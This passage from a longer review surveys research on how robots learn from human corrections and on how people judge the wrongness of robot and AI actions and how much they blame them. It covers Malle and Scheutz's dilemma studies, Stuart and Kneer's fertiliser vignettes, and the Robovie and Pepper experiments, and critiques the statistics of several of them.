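Suppose height has a weight of 0.2, the step size is 0.05, and the height total is 9 for the robot's path and 5 for the corrected one. The new weight is 0.2 − 0.05 × (5 − 9) = 0.4. Height now costs twice as much, so the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the task. If the new path has a total of 6 and the person nudges it down to 5 again, the weight rises only slightly, to 0.45. Once she stops pushing, the two paths are the same and the weight stays where it is. (Bajcsy and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign, because they state it for rewards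 to maximise. With costs, the sign flips.)

The rule follows from an assumption about how people push. If *w* stands for the weights, Φ for the feature totals, ξ_R for the robot's path and ξ_H for the path the person wants, then in terms of costs the assumption is:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, w) ∝ exp(−w·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

People are more likely to push towards paths they consider better, and less likely to make large changes, because pushing takes effort. The constant λ sets how much that effort counts. The software searches for weights that make the person's pushes probable but stay close to its starting weights. A series of approximations reduces this search to the single line of arithmetic above, which the robot can do while moving. In later simulations, described in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) found that this kind of quick update performed almost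 the same as a fuller solution that the robot would have to compute in advance.

A robot that learns weights, rather than memorising the corrected path, can apply a correction to later parts of the task. If someone pushes the arm closer to one table, the robot will also move it closer to a second table later in the task. But this works only for features the engineers included. If someone pushes the arm away because its motor is too loud, and noise isn't one of those features, the robot will learn nothing about noise and may learn something irrelevant.

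Pushes are also imprecise. Suppose a person pressing the mug down accidentally swings it nearer to a laptop, raising the total for closeness to the laptop from 3 to 5. If that feature had a weight of 0.3, the rule cuts the weight to 0.3 − 0.05 × (5 − 3) = 0.2, and the robot becomes less careful around the laptop. Losey and colleagues therefore restrict each update to the one feature the person most likely meant to change, here the height. This prevents some unintended changes, but it also misses part of the correction when a person wants to change two things at once.

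Bajcsy and colleagues tested their original version with ten people with technical backgrounds from the University of California, Berkeley. A robot arm carried a cup but tilted it, held it too high or passed it over a laptop, and participants corrected the arm by hand. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with an arm that used impedance control alone. With the learning robot they pushed less hard and for less time, and the cup ended up closer to the intended path.

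The statistics for these measures appear to treat all 120 attempts as independent, though they came from only ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers analysed participants' ratings person by person, and these also showed large differences. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the robot an average of 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without for understanding what they wanted, and 4.8 with learning and 1.8 without for collaborating well. They did not find the learning robot any easier to predict. One said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode" and do things correctly.

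The comparison was an easy test, since the other robot could not learn at all. The experimenters also showed participants the desired path, so nobody had to work out what the robot was doing wrong or decide whether it was worth fixing. And the robot's learning lasted only for that task. Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when a robot should apply such a lesson to later tasks, which is what the worker with the bolts would care about most.

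### Taking over the controls

Corrections to newer robots last beyond a single task. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by the company Physical Intelligence that combines human takeovers with the robot's own practice. Its core is a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a pair of robot arms. The researchers trained it to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes.

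Training happens in rounds. The robot attempts the task many times, sometimes alone and sometimes watched by a trained operator who can take control of its arms to prevent or undo a mistake. A person then marks each attempt as a success or a failure. From these marks, a second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished. If an action lowers that estimate by enough, the software labels it "positive", and otherwise "negative". This label is a two-valued version of the advantage function. The main network then trains on all the attempts, including the mistakes, with the labels attached. When the robot works, the software sets the label to "positive", which prompts the network to produce the kind of action that earned that label.

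The software labels all of the operator's corrections positive without applying this test. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrective actions, but they concede that even experts vary in quality, that stepping in disrupts the task, and that corrections do little for subtle matters such as overall speed. They see takeovers as mainly useful for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it would not have found by itself. A worker who grabbed the controls in a hurry might fix the immediate problem clumsily, and the system would learn to treat her clumsy movements as correct.

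For box assembly, each round used 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an operator could step in. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its starting level after the second. The robot eventually succeeded at both folding and labelling about 90% of the time within a ten-minute limit. For making espresso and handling a varied pile of laundry, the data collected on the robots more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

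It is hard to say how much of this came from the corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers used no human takeovers, and the number of items folded per hour still rose by 50% over two rounds. Another test without takeovers aimed to stop the robot from folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. People still judged which attempts had worked, so these robots were learning from evaluative feedback. Corrections may matter more for long tasks such as box assembly, where a robot might rarely reach the end without help, but these results can't confirm that because the box training always combined corrections with evaluative feedback.

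The people who took over from the robot were also trained operators whose job was to improve it. A warehouse worker has her own job to do, and correcting the robot might help whoever uses it next month more than it helps her. Physical Intelligence could ask its operators to watch for mistakes, but an employer who wants a warehouse worker to do the same may have to give her time for it and show her that the robot has changed.

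## Wrongness: which norms people hold machines to

When a worker tells the parts robot that it should have gone to bin five, she is only correcting an error about bolts. If she says that it should not have driven along the walkway while people were on it, she is holding it to a norm that she would also apply to a colleague. The 2021 prediction covers this second kind of judgement as well as blame.

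### Four judgements about one act

Before the robot sets off, a supervisor can ask whether it is *permitted* to use the walkway and whether it *ought* to. The answers can differ, because a rule may allow robots on the walkway at night without requiring them to use it. After the robot drives through and clips someone's ankle, a witness can ask whether that was *wrong* and how much the robot is to *blame* for the injury.

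*Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychology, groups permission and obligation as *norm judgements*, which people typically make about an intentional action before it happens. People usually call an act wrong after it has happened, and they take the agent's reasons into account. They use "morally wrong" almost entirely for deliberate acts. In a random sample of 100 uses from a large collection of American English, Malle found only one that described arguably unintentional behaviour. But people also blame agents for accidents they could have prevented.

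Researchers disagree about whether ordinary people keep these judgements apart. In one experiment Malle describes, 65% of participants said it was permissible to divert a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of several. Of those asked instead whether diverting it was wrong, 49% said it was, compared with the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" simply meant "not permissible". Other researchers have found almost identical ratings for "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Malle replies that those studies asked about acts already performed and used rating scales throughout, which may have led people to treat the questions as the same. That is plausible, but he acknowledges that no one has yet done a comprehensive comparison.

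Most experiments on machines use moral dilemmas. In the best known, four coal miners are trapped in a train without brakes that is heading for a wall. A repairman can switch the train to a side rail, where it will slow down safely but kill a miner working there. If he does, someone might call the act wrong because it killed a man who had been in no danger, but not blame the repairman, because he would have broken a norm whatever he did. Others might neither call it wrong nor blame him. Malle points out that a good enough reason can stop an act from being wrong, as when a father hurts his daughter by pulling sea urchin spines from her foot.

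### Sacrificing one miner to save four

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reported what they called the first comparison of people's moral judgements about humans and robots. They ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total, and asked about permissibility, wrongness and blame. The agent being judged was either a human or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot".

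Scheutz and Malle report that 71% of people found the sacrifice permissible and 70% found it not wrong. But participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not making it. They blamed the human more for switching the train than for doing nothing, even though they generally thought he was permitted to switch it. The researchers call this difference a *human-robot asymmetry*.

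This acceptance may not extend to every robot that sacrifices one person to save several. The lone miner's death is a side effect of the rescue, and Scheutz and Malle note that people are usually less accepting when one person's death is the means of saving the others.

The asymmetry was less consistent when the team tested it again. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz put versions of the dilemma to nearly 2,000 people in three experiments, mostly with drawings. The agent was a human, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI. Participants learned what the agent had decided, said whether the decision was morally wrong, and rated on a slider how much blame the agent deserved. The table shows how much more people blamed the agent for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing. A minus sign means people blamed the agent more for doing nothing.

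| Experiment | Human | Robot (mechanical-looking where drawn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, neutral wording | +20.1 | −7.4 |
| 2 | +18.1 | +13.4 |
| 3, text only | +30.7 | 0 |
| 3, with a drawing | +17.7 | −5.1 |

People consistently faulted the human for the sacrifice. The robot's figures fall on both sides of zero, so it is doubtful that people generally blame a robot more for standing by than for acting. Malle and Scheutz report that the second experiment failed to replicate. In the third, the asymmetry has a p-value of .08 with drawings. The published value for the text-only version, .031, matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about .06. The asymmetry also depended on wording, disappearing in the first experiment when the action was described as directing the train "toward the single miner".

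People blamed the humanoid robot in much the same pattern as they did the human, and Malle and Scheutz conclude that a robot's appearance can change how people judge it. That conclusion is still tentative. The two robots had identical descriptions and differed only in the drawing, but a direct comparison in the first experiment found no significant difference between them (p = .11).

People also judged the AI much as they judged the human. Malle and Scheutz suspect that most participants had no clear picture of "an AI" and relied instead on a general sense of right and wrong. ChatGPT's release in 2022 gave many people a clear picture, so this result is probably the most dated.

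None of the three experiments found a reliable asymmetry in wrongness. In the third, 25% of participants called the human's intervention wrong and 20% called his failure to intervene wrong. For the mechanical robot, the figures were 18% and 24%. This difference between the human and the robot could easily be chance (p = .31).

Some participants must have blamed the human for an act they did not call wrong. Average blame for his intervention in that experiment was around 50 out of 100. Even if the quarter who called it wrong had all chosen the maximum, the rest would have averaged about a third of the scale. The answer formats may explain part of this, since participants could assign a little blame on a slider but had to answer yes or no on whether the act was wrong.

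These participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that American researchers often use. Takanori Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz therefore compared Japanese and US participants in 2021. They again found that people blamed robots more than humans for declining to make the sacrifice. This makes a purely American explanation, such as the influence of Hollywood's robots, less likely. However, comparing Japan and the US is a narrow test of culture, because both are wealthy countries with long experience of robots.

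### Orders and excuses

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, tested whether people want machines to save the greatest number in other dilemmas too. It used a story adapted from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the missile could kill a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the strike or cancels it.

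The researchers recruited 720 people for the first study and analysed the answers of those who accepted that a machine could make moral decisions. Of these, 26% said it was wrong for the human pilot to cancel and 15% said it was wrong for him to launch. For the two machines combined, the figures were 20% and 28%, so judgments of wrongness did depend on the type of agent in this study (p = .02).

Blame showed a similar pattern. People generally blamed agents more for cancelling, but this extra blame was about 14 points greater for the pilot than for the machines. The difference was small (d = 0.22, about a fifth of a standard deviation). It also went against the idea that people want machines to be more willing to sacrifice lives. If they did, they should have been especially critical of a machine that cancelled.

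Malle and his co-authors considered two explanations. People might apply different norms to humans and machines, or they might apply the same norms but accept different excuses. To distinguish between them, they ran two more studies in which participants said what the agent should do before learning what it did. About 83% said the pilot should launch, 83% said the AI should, and 80% said the drone should. Participants therefore saw nearly the same obligations for all three, yet those in the second study still blamed the pilot and the AI differently.

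The researchers therefore favour the second explanation, that people grant machines fewer *justifications*, or reasons that make an act more acceptable. A human pilot who launches can say he was following orders, while one who cancels has disobeyed them. If people do not see a machine as part of the chain of command, orders neither excuse it for launching nor count against it for cancelling.

In the third study, the researchers gave some pilots full authority to decide, which should have made disobedience less of an issue. The extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, although the change was not quite significant (p = .07). The researchers also described the drone as "autonomous" only once, to make it seem less independent, and the gap between drone and pilot was no longer significant (p = .24). Both changes went in the predicted direction, but people may still have judged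 the drone and pilot differently. The researchers inferred the excuses largely from the pattern of blame, so a more direct test would ask people how justified each agent was.

The same account could explain people's responses to the mine scenario. They may sympathise with a repairman who cannot bring himself to kill a man, but see no such excuse for a robot they imagine feels no guilt. But the 2015 experiments also found that people more strongly expected the robot to sacrifice the man, so different norms could also explain the responses.

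Stuart and Kneer found that wrongness judgments hardly varied between a human, a company and a robot. This fits the idea of shared norms, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that people accept some excuses only from humans. If a good reason can make an act less wrong, people who accept that reason only from humans should judge the same act more harshly when a machine does it. One possible explanation is that the agent in the story knowingly ran a risk, and a human may have had no better excuse for that than a robot. Another is that excuses affect blame much more than wrongness. Malle says there is no direct evidence yet on how strongly justifications affect wrongness, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

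### People who refuse to judge a machine

Some participants reject the premise that a machine can act morally or immorally. When asked to explain their answers, they write that the machine is "merely programmed" or "not a person", or they hold the programmers responsible. In the 2016 experiments, 12% to 17% of participants rejected the premise when asked whether a machine's decision was wrong, and 23% to 36% did so when asked how much blame the machine deserved. In the first study of the missile strike, 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone denied that the machine was a moral agent.

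People object less to calling a machine's act wrong than to blaming the machine. Malle and Scheutz think this is because wrongness is about the act, while blame is about the agent.

Refusals can lower the averages a lot, because many refusers set the blame slider to zero. In the first of the 2016 experiments, 56 of the roughly 160 people who judged the mechanical robot refused to treat it as a target of blame. The robot's average blame for doing nothing was 31.4, close to the human's 27.8. If all the refusers had chosen zero, the average among everyone else would be about 48, and the robot would look much more heavily blamed than the human. This is an upper limit, since not every refuser chose zero. A zero can mean that the robot did nothing blameworthy or that the question makes no sense, and the raw average does not separate the two.

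Excluding the refusers also makes the groups less comparable. The researchers assign people to the human or the machine story at random so that the groups are alike, but then they exclude people only from the machine groups. Once they had excluded half of those who read about the drone, they were comparing people in general with people who find a moral drone believable, who may blame more readily anyway.

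Malle and colleagues argue that this does not affect their main comparison. Most refusers give little or no blame whatever the machine does, so they lower its average without changing the difference between launching and cancelling. This argument holds only if people refuse equally often after either decision. In the second 2016 experiment, they refused more often when the agent had done nothing. Reporting the refusal rate, along with the averages with and without refusers, would show readers how much refusers affect the results.

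Studies that use online stories may also underestimate how often people refuse to blame or punish robots. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) found that participants in the laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish the robot, and concluded that people are more likely to punish robots online than offline. Online participants may go along with a fictional premise that would seem odd with an actual machine in the room.

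### Norms that depend on rank

Most workplace wrongs don't put lives at risk. *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) compared judgments of people and machines across a wider range of offences. It used moral foundations theory, which sorts violations into six kinds: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression. In its stories, a robot referee made bad calls to help its favoured team, a robotic mascot booed its own school, and a weight-loss kiosk told a woman how fat she looked in her jeans.

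Their better-controlled study had 281 participants, who each judged six offences committed either by humans or by machines, in closely matched wording. On a five-point scale, average wrongness was 3.56 for humans and 3.41 for machines. Average blame was 3.88 for humans and 2.34 for machines, a gap about ten times as large. Maninger and Shank did not separate out people who think that blaming a machine makes no sense, so those people could account for part of the blame gap. Even so, the results support the view that people apply many of the same norms to machines as to humans but hesitate to blame machines.

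Maninger and Shank found that people judged harm and subversion to be worse when a human was responsible than when a machine was, but found no significant difference for unfairness, betrayal and oppression. An earlier study of theirs had also shown a difference for betrayal, but it compared new answers about machines with older answers about people, and the difference disappeared once the stories matched more closely.

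Participants also said which kind of norm each act had violated. When a human defied authority, 56% identified the offence as subversion, but only 21% did so for a machine. 39% saw nothing wrong in the machine's behaviour, compared with 18% for the human. People also recognised oppression less often in machines (34% against 53%), though they were about as likely to see nothing wrong in a machine's act as in a human's. Maninger and Shank suggest that people apply norms about outcomes to any agent, but apply norms about social roles mainly to those who hold them. This fits the missile study, in which people seemed to see the machine as outside the chain of command.

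However, the evidence on subversion comes from just two stories, and the human and robot versions differed. In one, a person turns away and leaves while "their boss" questions their work, whereas in the other version a robot does this to "its user". Walking away from a boss defies someone with authority, but a robot that turns away from its user may just seem to be malfunctioning. People might judge the parts robot more like a colleague if it had a named supervisor and ignored her instructions.

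## Blame: holding the machine itself at fault

People apply many of the same norms to machines as to humans, but they are slower to blame a machine. One likely reason is that blame needs more justification than a judgement of wrongness. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) point out in *A Theory of Blame* that people can call an act "just wrong" without explaining why. Someone who blamed a person but couldn't say why would sound unreasonable.

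### The path model

Their *path model* describes how an observer arrives at blame. She notices that an event broke a norm, then works out whether an agent caused it. If one did, she decides whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, she weighs the agent's reasons, and a good reason lowers the blame. If not, she considers whether the agent had a duty to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, including the ability to foresee it. She blames the agent for an accident only if she believes or assumes that it had both the duty and the capacity.

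The agent must also be *morally eligible*, by which Malle and colleagues mean that the norm applies to the agent's role and that the agent can understand norms, remember them and change its behaviour to follow them. Infants cannot do this, so people don't blame them.

The table applies these steps to the parts robot bringing the wrong tray of bolts and shows which steps require the worker to think of the robot as having a mind.

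| Step | What the worker would have to think | Does it require a mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The bench should have received 6 mm bolts | No |
| Cause | The robot brought the wrong tray | No |
| Eligibility | The robot can grasp that it should bring the right part, and adjust | Yes |
| Intention | It meant to bring the 8 mm bolts | Yes |
| Reasons, if it meant to | It chose the nearer tray to save its battery, which wasn't a good enough reason | Yes |
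| Duty, if it didn't | Checking the label was its job | Not by itself |
| Capacity, if it didn't | It could have noticed that the label was smudged, and asked | Partly |

Blame depends heavily on whether the worker considers the robot eligible for it. Without that step, the worker could blame a smoke alarm for an accident, since detecting smoke is its job and it had a working sensor. The participants in Malle's experiments who refused to blame a machine because it was "merely programmed" seem to have judged it ineligible. Other workers might consider the robot eligible and still not blame it, for instance because the night shift had mislabelled the tray and the robot had no way to detect the error.

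The intentional branch requires people to attribute the most to the robot. According to Malle and colleagues, people ordinarily think an intentional act involves a desire, a belief, an intention, the skill to carry it out and awareness of doing so. A worker who says the robot was "trying to save its battery" attributes several of these to it, although she may be speaking loosely.

Malle and colleagues tested the order of the steps in their own laboratory. They briefly described bad events to people and let them ask for more information. People mostly asked who or what had caused the event, then whether the agent had done it on purpose, and then, for intentional acts, why. When the researchers instead offered pieces of information, people accepted them in much the same order, even with only two seconds to decide. People were also slower to revise their blame when new facts changed whether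 the act seemed intentional. For example, most people who are told that Eric broke Monica's arm assume it was an accident, so when they learn his reason for doing it, they have to go back and reconsider whether he meant to.

These tests concerned people, but some evidence suggests that the steps carry over to robots. Stuart and Kneer describe a study by Voiklis and colleagues in which participants explained their blame for a robot by referring to its thoughts, intentions and ability to choose, as they did for a human. In another study, by van der Woerdt and Haselager, people blamed robots more for failures that seemed to come from lack of effort than from lack of ability. The path model would predict this, because an agent that could have tried harder could have prevented the failure.

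One part of the model, the social pressure to blame fairly, may fit robots less well. Blaming someone publicly can hurt them and damage a relationship, and *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that communities therefore expect people to back up their blame with evidence. Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, describe experiments in which people disapproved of harsh criticism for mild offences but were more tolerant of mild criticism for serious ones. A worker who unfairly blames a robot hurts no colleague's feelings, and probably nobody will ask her to justify herself, so she may take less care over the model's steps than she would when blaming a person.

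### Which comes first, the mind or the blame?

*Mind perception* is psychologists' term for the belief that something can think and act (agency) or feel (experience). The path model relies mainly on agency, since an agent could understand a norm and foresee an accident without being able to feel pain. *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*, a Neuroscience News summary of work by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, lists autonomy among the perceived capacities that could make people more willing to hold a machine morally responsible.

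When asked directly, people say that robots don't have much of a mind. Stuart and Kneer mention a study by Jaime Banks in which roughly 60% of participants said that a particular robot had no mind. But people may assume something different when a robot has just failed them.

People may also blame first and then find mental states to fit. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, contrast theories of this kind with theories in which people infer mental states before they blame. Spellman, replying to the path model in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that people may go back and forth between judging what caused the event and assigning blame, with each judgment affecting the other. Malle and colleagues accept that people can skip steps when they already have the information, and that emotion and motives can affect each step.

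This matters for robots because their minds are so open to interpretation. Science of Intelligence's *Friendly or hostile* describes experiments in which people were told that a robot had behaved helpfully or harmfully, and then began to see mental states and emotional expressions in its unchanged face. An annoyed worker might similarly decide that the robot "knew perfectly well" because she already wanted to blame it. So if people who see more mind in a robot also blame it more, that does not show which caused which. Researchers can get closer to an answer by changing what the robot knows and measuring whether blame changes too.

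### Jarvis and the fertiliser

Stuart and Kneer did this with a vignette study, in which participants read a short story. They recruited 614 people in the US through Mechanical Turk and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or rushed the main task.

In the story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a dry season leaves the groundwater badly polluted and many people fall seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed. Each participant read one of the 12 versions, so about 43 people judged each.

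Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, each from 1 to 7. The table shows each factor's effect on the two ratings as partial eta squared, the percentage of variation in ratings that the factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 18.9% (p < .001) | 21.9% (p < .001) |
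| Human, company or robot | 0.1% (p = .758) | 3.8% (p < .001) |
| Harm or no harm | 1.8% (p = .002) | 0.2% (p = .295) |
| Type of agent combined with outcome | 2.5% (p = .002) | 4.0% (p < .001) |

Knowledge mattered far more than any other factor. People judged Jarvis more harshly for knowingly running a risk, and the effect was about as strong for the robot as for the human. They blamed the company about as much as the human. They blamed the robot somewhat less than either, though the difference was not significant (p = .098) when the robot didn't know about the pollution and no harm followed. In the preprint, Stuart and Kneer had expected people to blame the human most, the company less and the robot least.

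Participants also rated whether Jarvis knew that the groundwater would be polluted and whether Jarvis wanted to pollute it. Neither rating differed significantly overall between the human, the company and the robot. Stuart and Kneer think this is a plausible reason why the moral judgements were so similar. However, participants had read either "Jarvis knows this" or "Jarvis does not know this" in the story, so those who agreed that the robot knew may just have been reading carefully. The ratings of desire are more informative because the story didn't mention what Jarvis wanted. They were below the midpoint for all three agents, so participants did not generally think that any of them wanted to pollute the water.

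### Did people mean that the robot knew?

People often describe machines as if they had minds. A passenger might say that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes when it indicates, because this is easier than explaining its software. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. Stuart and Kneer reasoned that if participants were only using this kind of shorthand, they should choose more cautious wording when they had the chance.

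The next screen therefore showed four statements together: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" about it (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. Participants rated their agreement with each. They did not favour the cautious wordings any more for the robot than for the human or the company (p = .390), and Stuart and Kneer concluded that people meant it when they said the robot knew.

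The test was too weak to establish this. Participants rated each statement separately, so they never had to choose between them, and anyone who knows something also has information about it. Among those who judged the robot, ratings of "knew" with and without quotation marks were almost perfectly correlated (.97). Many people may have thought the two statements were the same item repeated. A better test would have participants pick the one statement that best described the robot.

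### Less blame after harm

People usually blame someone more when a risk ends badly. Stuart and Kneer found signs of the opposite for the robot, which they called the *inverse outcome effect*. When the robot knew about the pollution, people blamed it less if others fell ill than if the rain prevented any harm (p = .047). When it didn't know, the difference was in the same direction but not significant (p = .078). The effect is only a difference between robots that caused harm and robots that didn't. People did not blame the robot more than the human, even when no one was harmed.

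The p-value below .001 in the last row of the table supports only the claim that the outcome affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the others. Part of that difference arose because people blamed the human and the company more after harm when those two did not know about the pollution (both p < .035). The claim that harm lowered the robot's blame rests on the two comparisons with p-values of .047 and .078, each involving about 90 people.

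The two results come from separate groups of people and agree in direction, so it is reasonable to combine them. Stouffer's method, a standard way to do this, gives a p-value of about .008, which is more convincing than either result alone. But Stuart and Kneer had not predicted the effect, which they called "astonishing", and they noticed it among many comparisons. For these reasons, and because the effect comes from a single story, it needs a new test.

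The October 2021 article does not provide one, because it reports the same 513 people and the same p-values as the preprint. The preprint says the effect on blame seems to arise because people credit the harmful robot with less knowledge, while the article calls this a plausible hypothesis that needs more research. The article's caution is justified, since the overall test for this pattern in the knowledge ratings was not significant (p = .102). The preprint also lists a question about whether Jarvis polluted the water intentionally but reports no results for it, and the article omits the question.

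The preprint offers several explanations for why people may blame the robot less after a disaster. They may want to find a human who is really responsible. They may use blame to teach, and think that after real harm a person should be the one to learn. Or they may want to make an example of someone, which is hard to do with a robot because unplugging one does not deter others. The article keeps only the first explanation, which the experiment could not test because participants rated how much blame Jarvis deserved, but not anyone else.

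Stuart and Kneer did not find this effect in their next study. If it is real, though, a robot that learned from blame might come to prefer risks that end in harm.

### What a robot has to understand

Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* used almost the same story to test how capable a robot must be before people blame it. This time Jarvis was always a robot, and always knew there was a 20% chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater. Using the fertiliser anyway would count as *recklessness*, which means knowingly taking a substantial risk of harm.

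The 347 participants read about one of three robots. The simplest had concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield" but not "pollution" or "human health", and could interact with people only in limited ways. The middle one had the missing concepts, could converse, and formed and tested hypotheses about what people were thinking, an ability psychologists call *theory of mind*. The most advanced also had something like emotions. It learned "distress", for instance, by associating it with a low battery or an overheating motor.

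The robot's ability explained 35% of the variation in whether people thought it knew about the danger, and 13% of the variation in blame. Perceived knowledge and blame both rose between the simplest robot and the middle one, then levelled off. Adding emotions had no detectable effect. These results fit the path model, in which blame depends more on what an agent can understand and foresee than on what it can feel, though participants may not have seen battery-based distress as much of an emotion.

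The robot's ability made no significant difference to how wrong people judged its action to be (p = .622). They were about as ready to say that the simplest robot had acted wrongly as they were for more capable robots, but they blamed it less. Kneer and Stuart find this curious because it allows for a wrong act that nobody is to blame for. It is less puzzling if people first judged the use of the fertiliser against a norm, and only then considered whether the robot could have understood that norm.

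Kneer and Stuart conclude that people require a machine to have theory of mind before they blame it. Their experiment cannot isolate the effect of theory of mind, because the middle robot also gained the concepts of pollution and health and the ability to converse. Any one of these might have been enough for people to blame it. The simplest robot's story was also nearly contradictory, because the robot was aware of a risk of pollution but lacked the concept of pollution. Participants may therefore have decided that it didn't really know about the risk. To test theory of mind, researchers would have to add it to a robot that already had the other concepts and abilities.

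The study is more useful as a check on the inverse outcome effect. Harm made no significant difference to how much people blamed the robot (p = .418), although roughly 170 people judged each outcome, nearly twice as many as in the original robot versions. But the study did not repeat the original exactly. In the earlier story the fertiliser was certain to cause some pollution, whereas here the chance was only one in five. The question also changed, from how much blame Jarvis deserved to how much it deserved "for using the new fertilizer", which directs attention to the decision rather than its outcome.

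Stuart and Kneer cite a study by Joo-Wha Hong that gives more reason to doubt the inverse outcome effect. People in the study blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the gap grew with the harm. Outcomes may affect blame differently on roads and on farms, but then the inverse outcome effect would not apply to robots in general.

### The robot that withheld $20

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had a humanoid robot called Robovie cheat 40 undergraduates out of money, so the students experienced the harm themselves rather than reading about a robot on a farm. Each student spent about 15 minutes with Robovie. A hidden person controlled the robot, but the students thought it was acting by itself.

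In the experiment Ackerman describes in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, the robot Robovie made small talk with each student, then offered $20 for finding at least seven items in a two-minute visual scavenger hunt. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to succeed, but Robovie said the student had found only five and stuck to this when students objected. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), some students accused it of lying or cheating.

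In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie at least partly accountable for depriving them of the prize. They held it less accountable than they would a human, but more than they would a vending machine. Half said they thought it was conscious, and only about 30% believed it had emotions. Some must therefore have held it accountable without believing it had emotions, which is further evidence that people don't have to think something can feel before they blame it.

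The students moved through most of the path model very quickly because the norm was obvious, the robot had plainly caused the loss, and keeping score was its job. It was less clear whether Robovie had caused the loss on purpose. A student who accused it of lying had decided that it had, while one who thought it had miscounted could still blame it for refusing to check.

With only 40 students, the true figure for people like them could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The comparison with a human was also hypothetical, because no student lost the game to a human referee. "At least partly accountable" covers everything from a slight reservation to real resentment.

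Meeting a robot in person does not reliably lead people to blame it, though. Participants in Lee and colleagues' laboratory study were unwilling to blame theirs. The students who met Robovie had personally lost something, had a friendly conversation with the robot beforehand, and then found that it would not admit a mistake. Any of these might explain the difference. A person was also running Robovie's side of the conversation, which was well beyond what robots could manage in 2012. The students were partly right that someone was deceiving them, but it was the researchers who did so.

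### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

A robot's manner may affect whether people see its errors as faults in a machine or as bad behaviour. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied this with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men took part, and a hidden operator controlled the robot from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded with half of the men, and said the same things to the others without moving.

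Each man had three sessions with the robot, Pepper. They chatted about topics like travel and music, and then made decisions together. In one task, he imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper then argued for a different one. In another, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change his ranking. Pepper behaved sensibly in the first two sessions, but in the third it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted him and asked him to repeat himself.

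The men's trust fell sharply whether or not Pepper was expressive, and its influence on their decisions fell by more than half. Their brain responses differed between the two versions. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in two regions at the front of the brain, one of which people use to work out what others intend, and the two regions became more closely coordinated. The researchers did not find this coordination with the motionless robot. Men with more oxytocin, a hormone better known for its part in bonding, trusted the expressive robot less when it made errors.

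The researchers infer that people took the expressive robot's errors as social violations and the motionless robot's as malfunctions. In IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, they write that an animated robot's error engages "the machinery you use to judge people". If so, a few nods and gestures may be enough to make people wonder what the robot meant, which is a first step towards blaming it.

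The data do not establish that inference. Both robots broke the same social norms by interrupting and arguing badly, and the evidence that the men saw this differently comes mainly from their brain activity. Extra activity in these regions might mean that the men were judging the robot's intentions or were confused by a lively partner that had stopped making sense. The researchers could have asked them whether Pepper was being rude or had broken down.

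The errors also always came last in the main experiment, after the men had been talking to a robot for some time. Topoglu and colleagues describe the support from further analyses, including some with a varied order, as small but consistent. Their proposed chain from brain activity to oxytocin to lower trust and influence is exploratory. All the participants were young men, and they met only one model of robot.

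Most importantly, the experiment measured trust, which may not reflect blame. A worker may stop relying on a robot with a faulty scanner without thinking the robot is at fault. She may also blame a robot for interrupting her but still take its advice about the bolts because it is usually right.

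## Dividing blame between a person and a robot teammate

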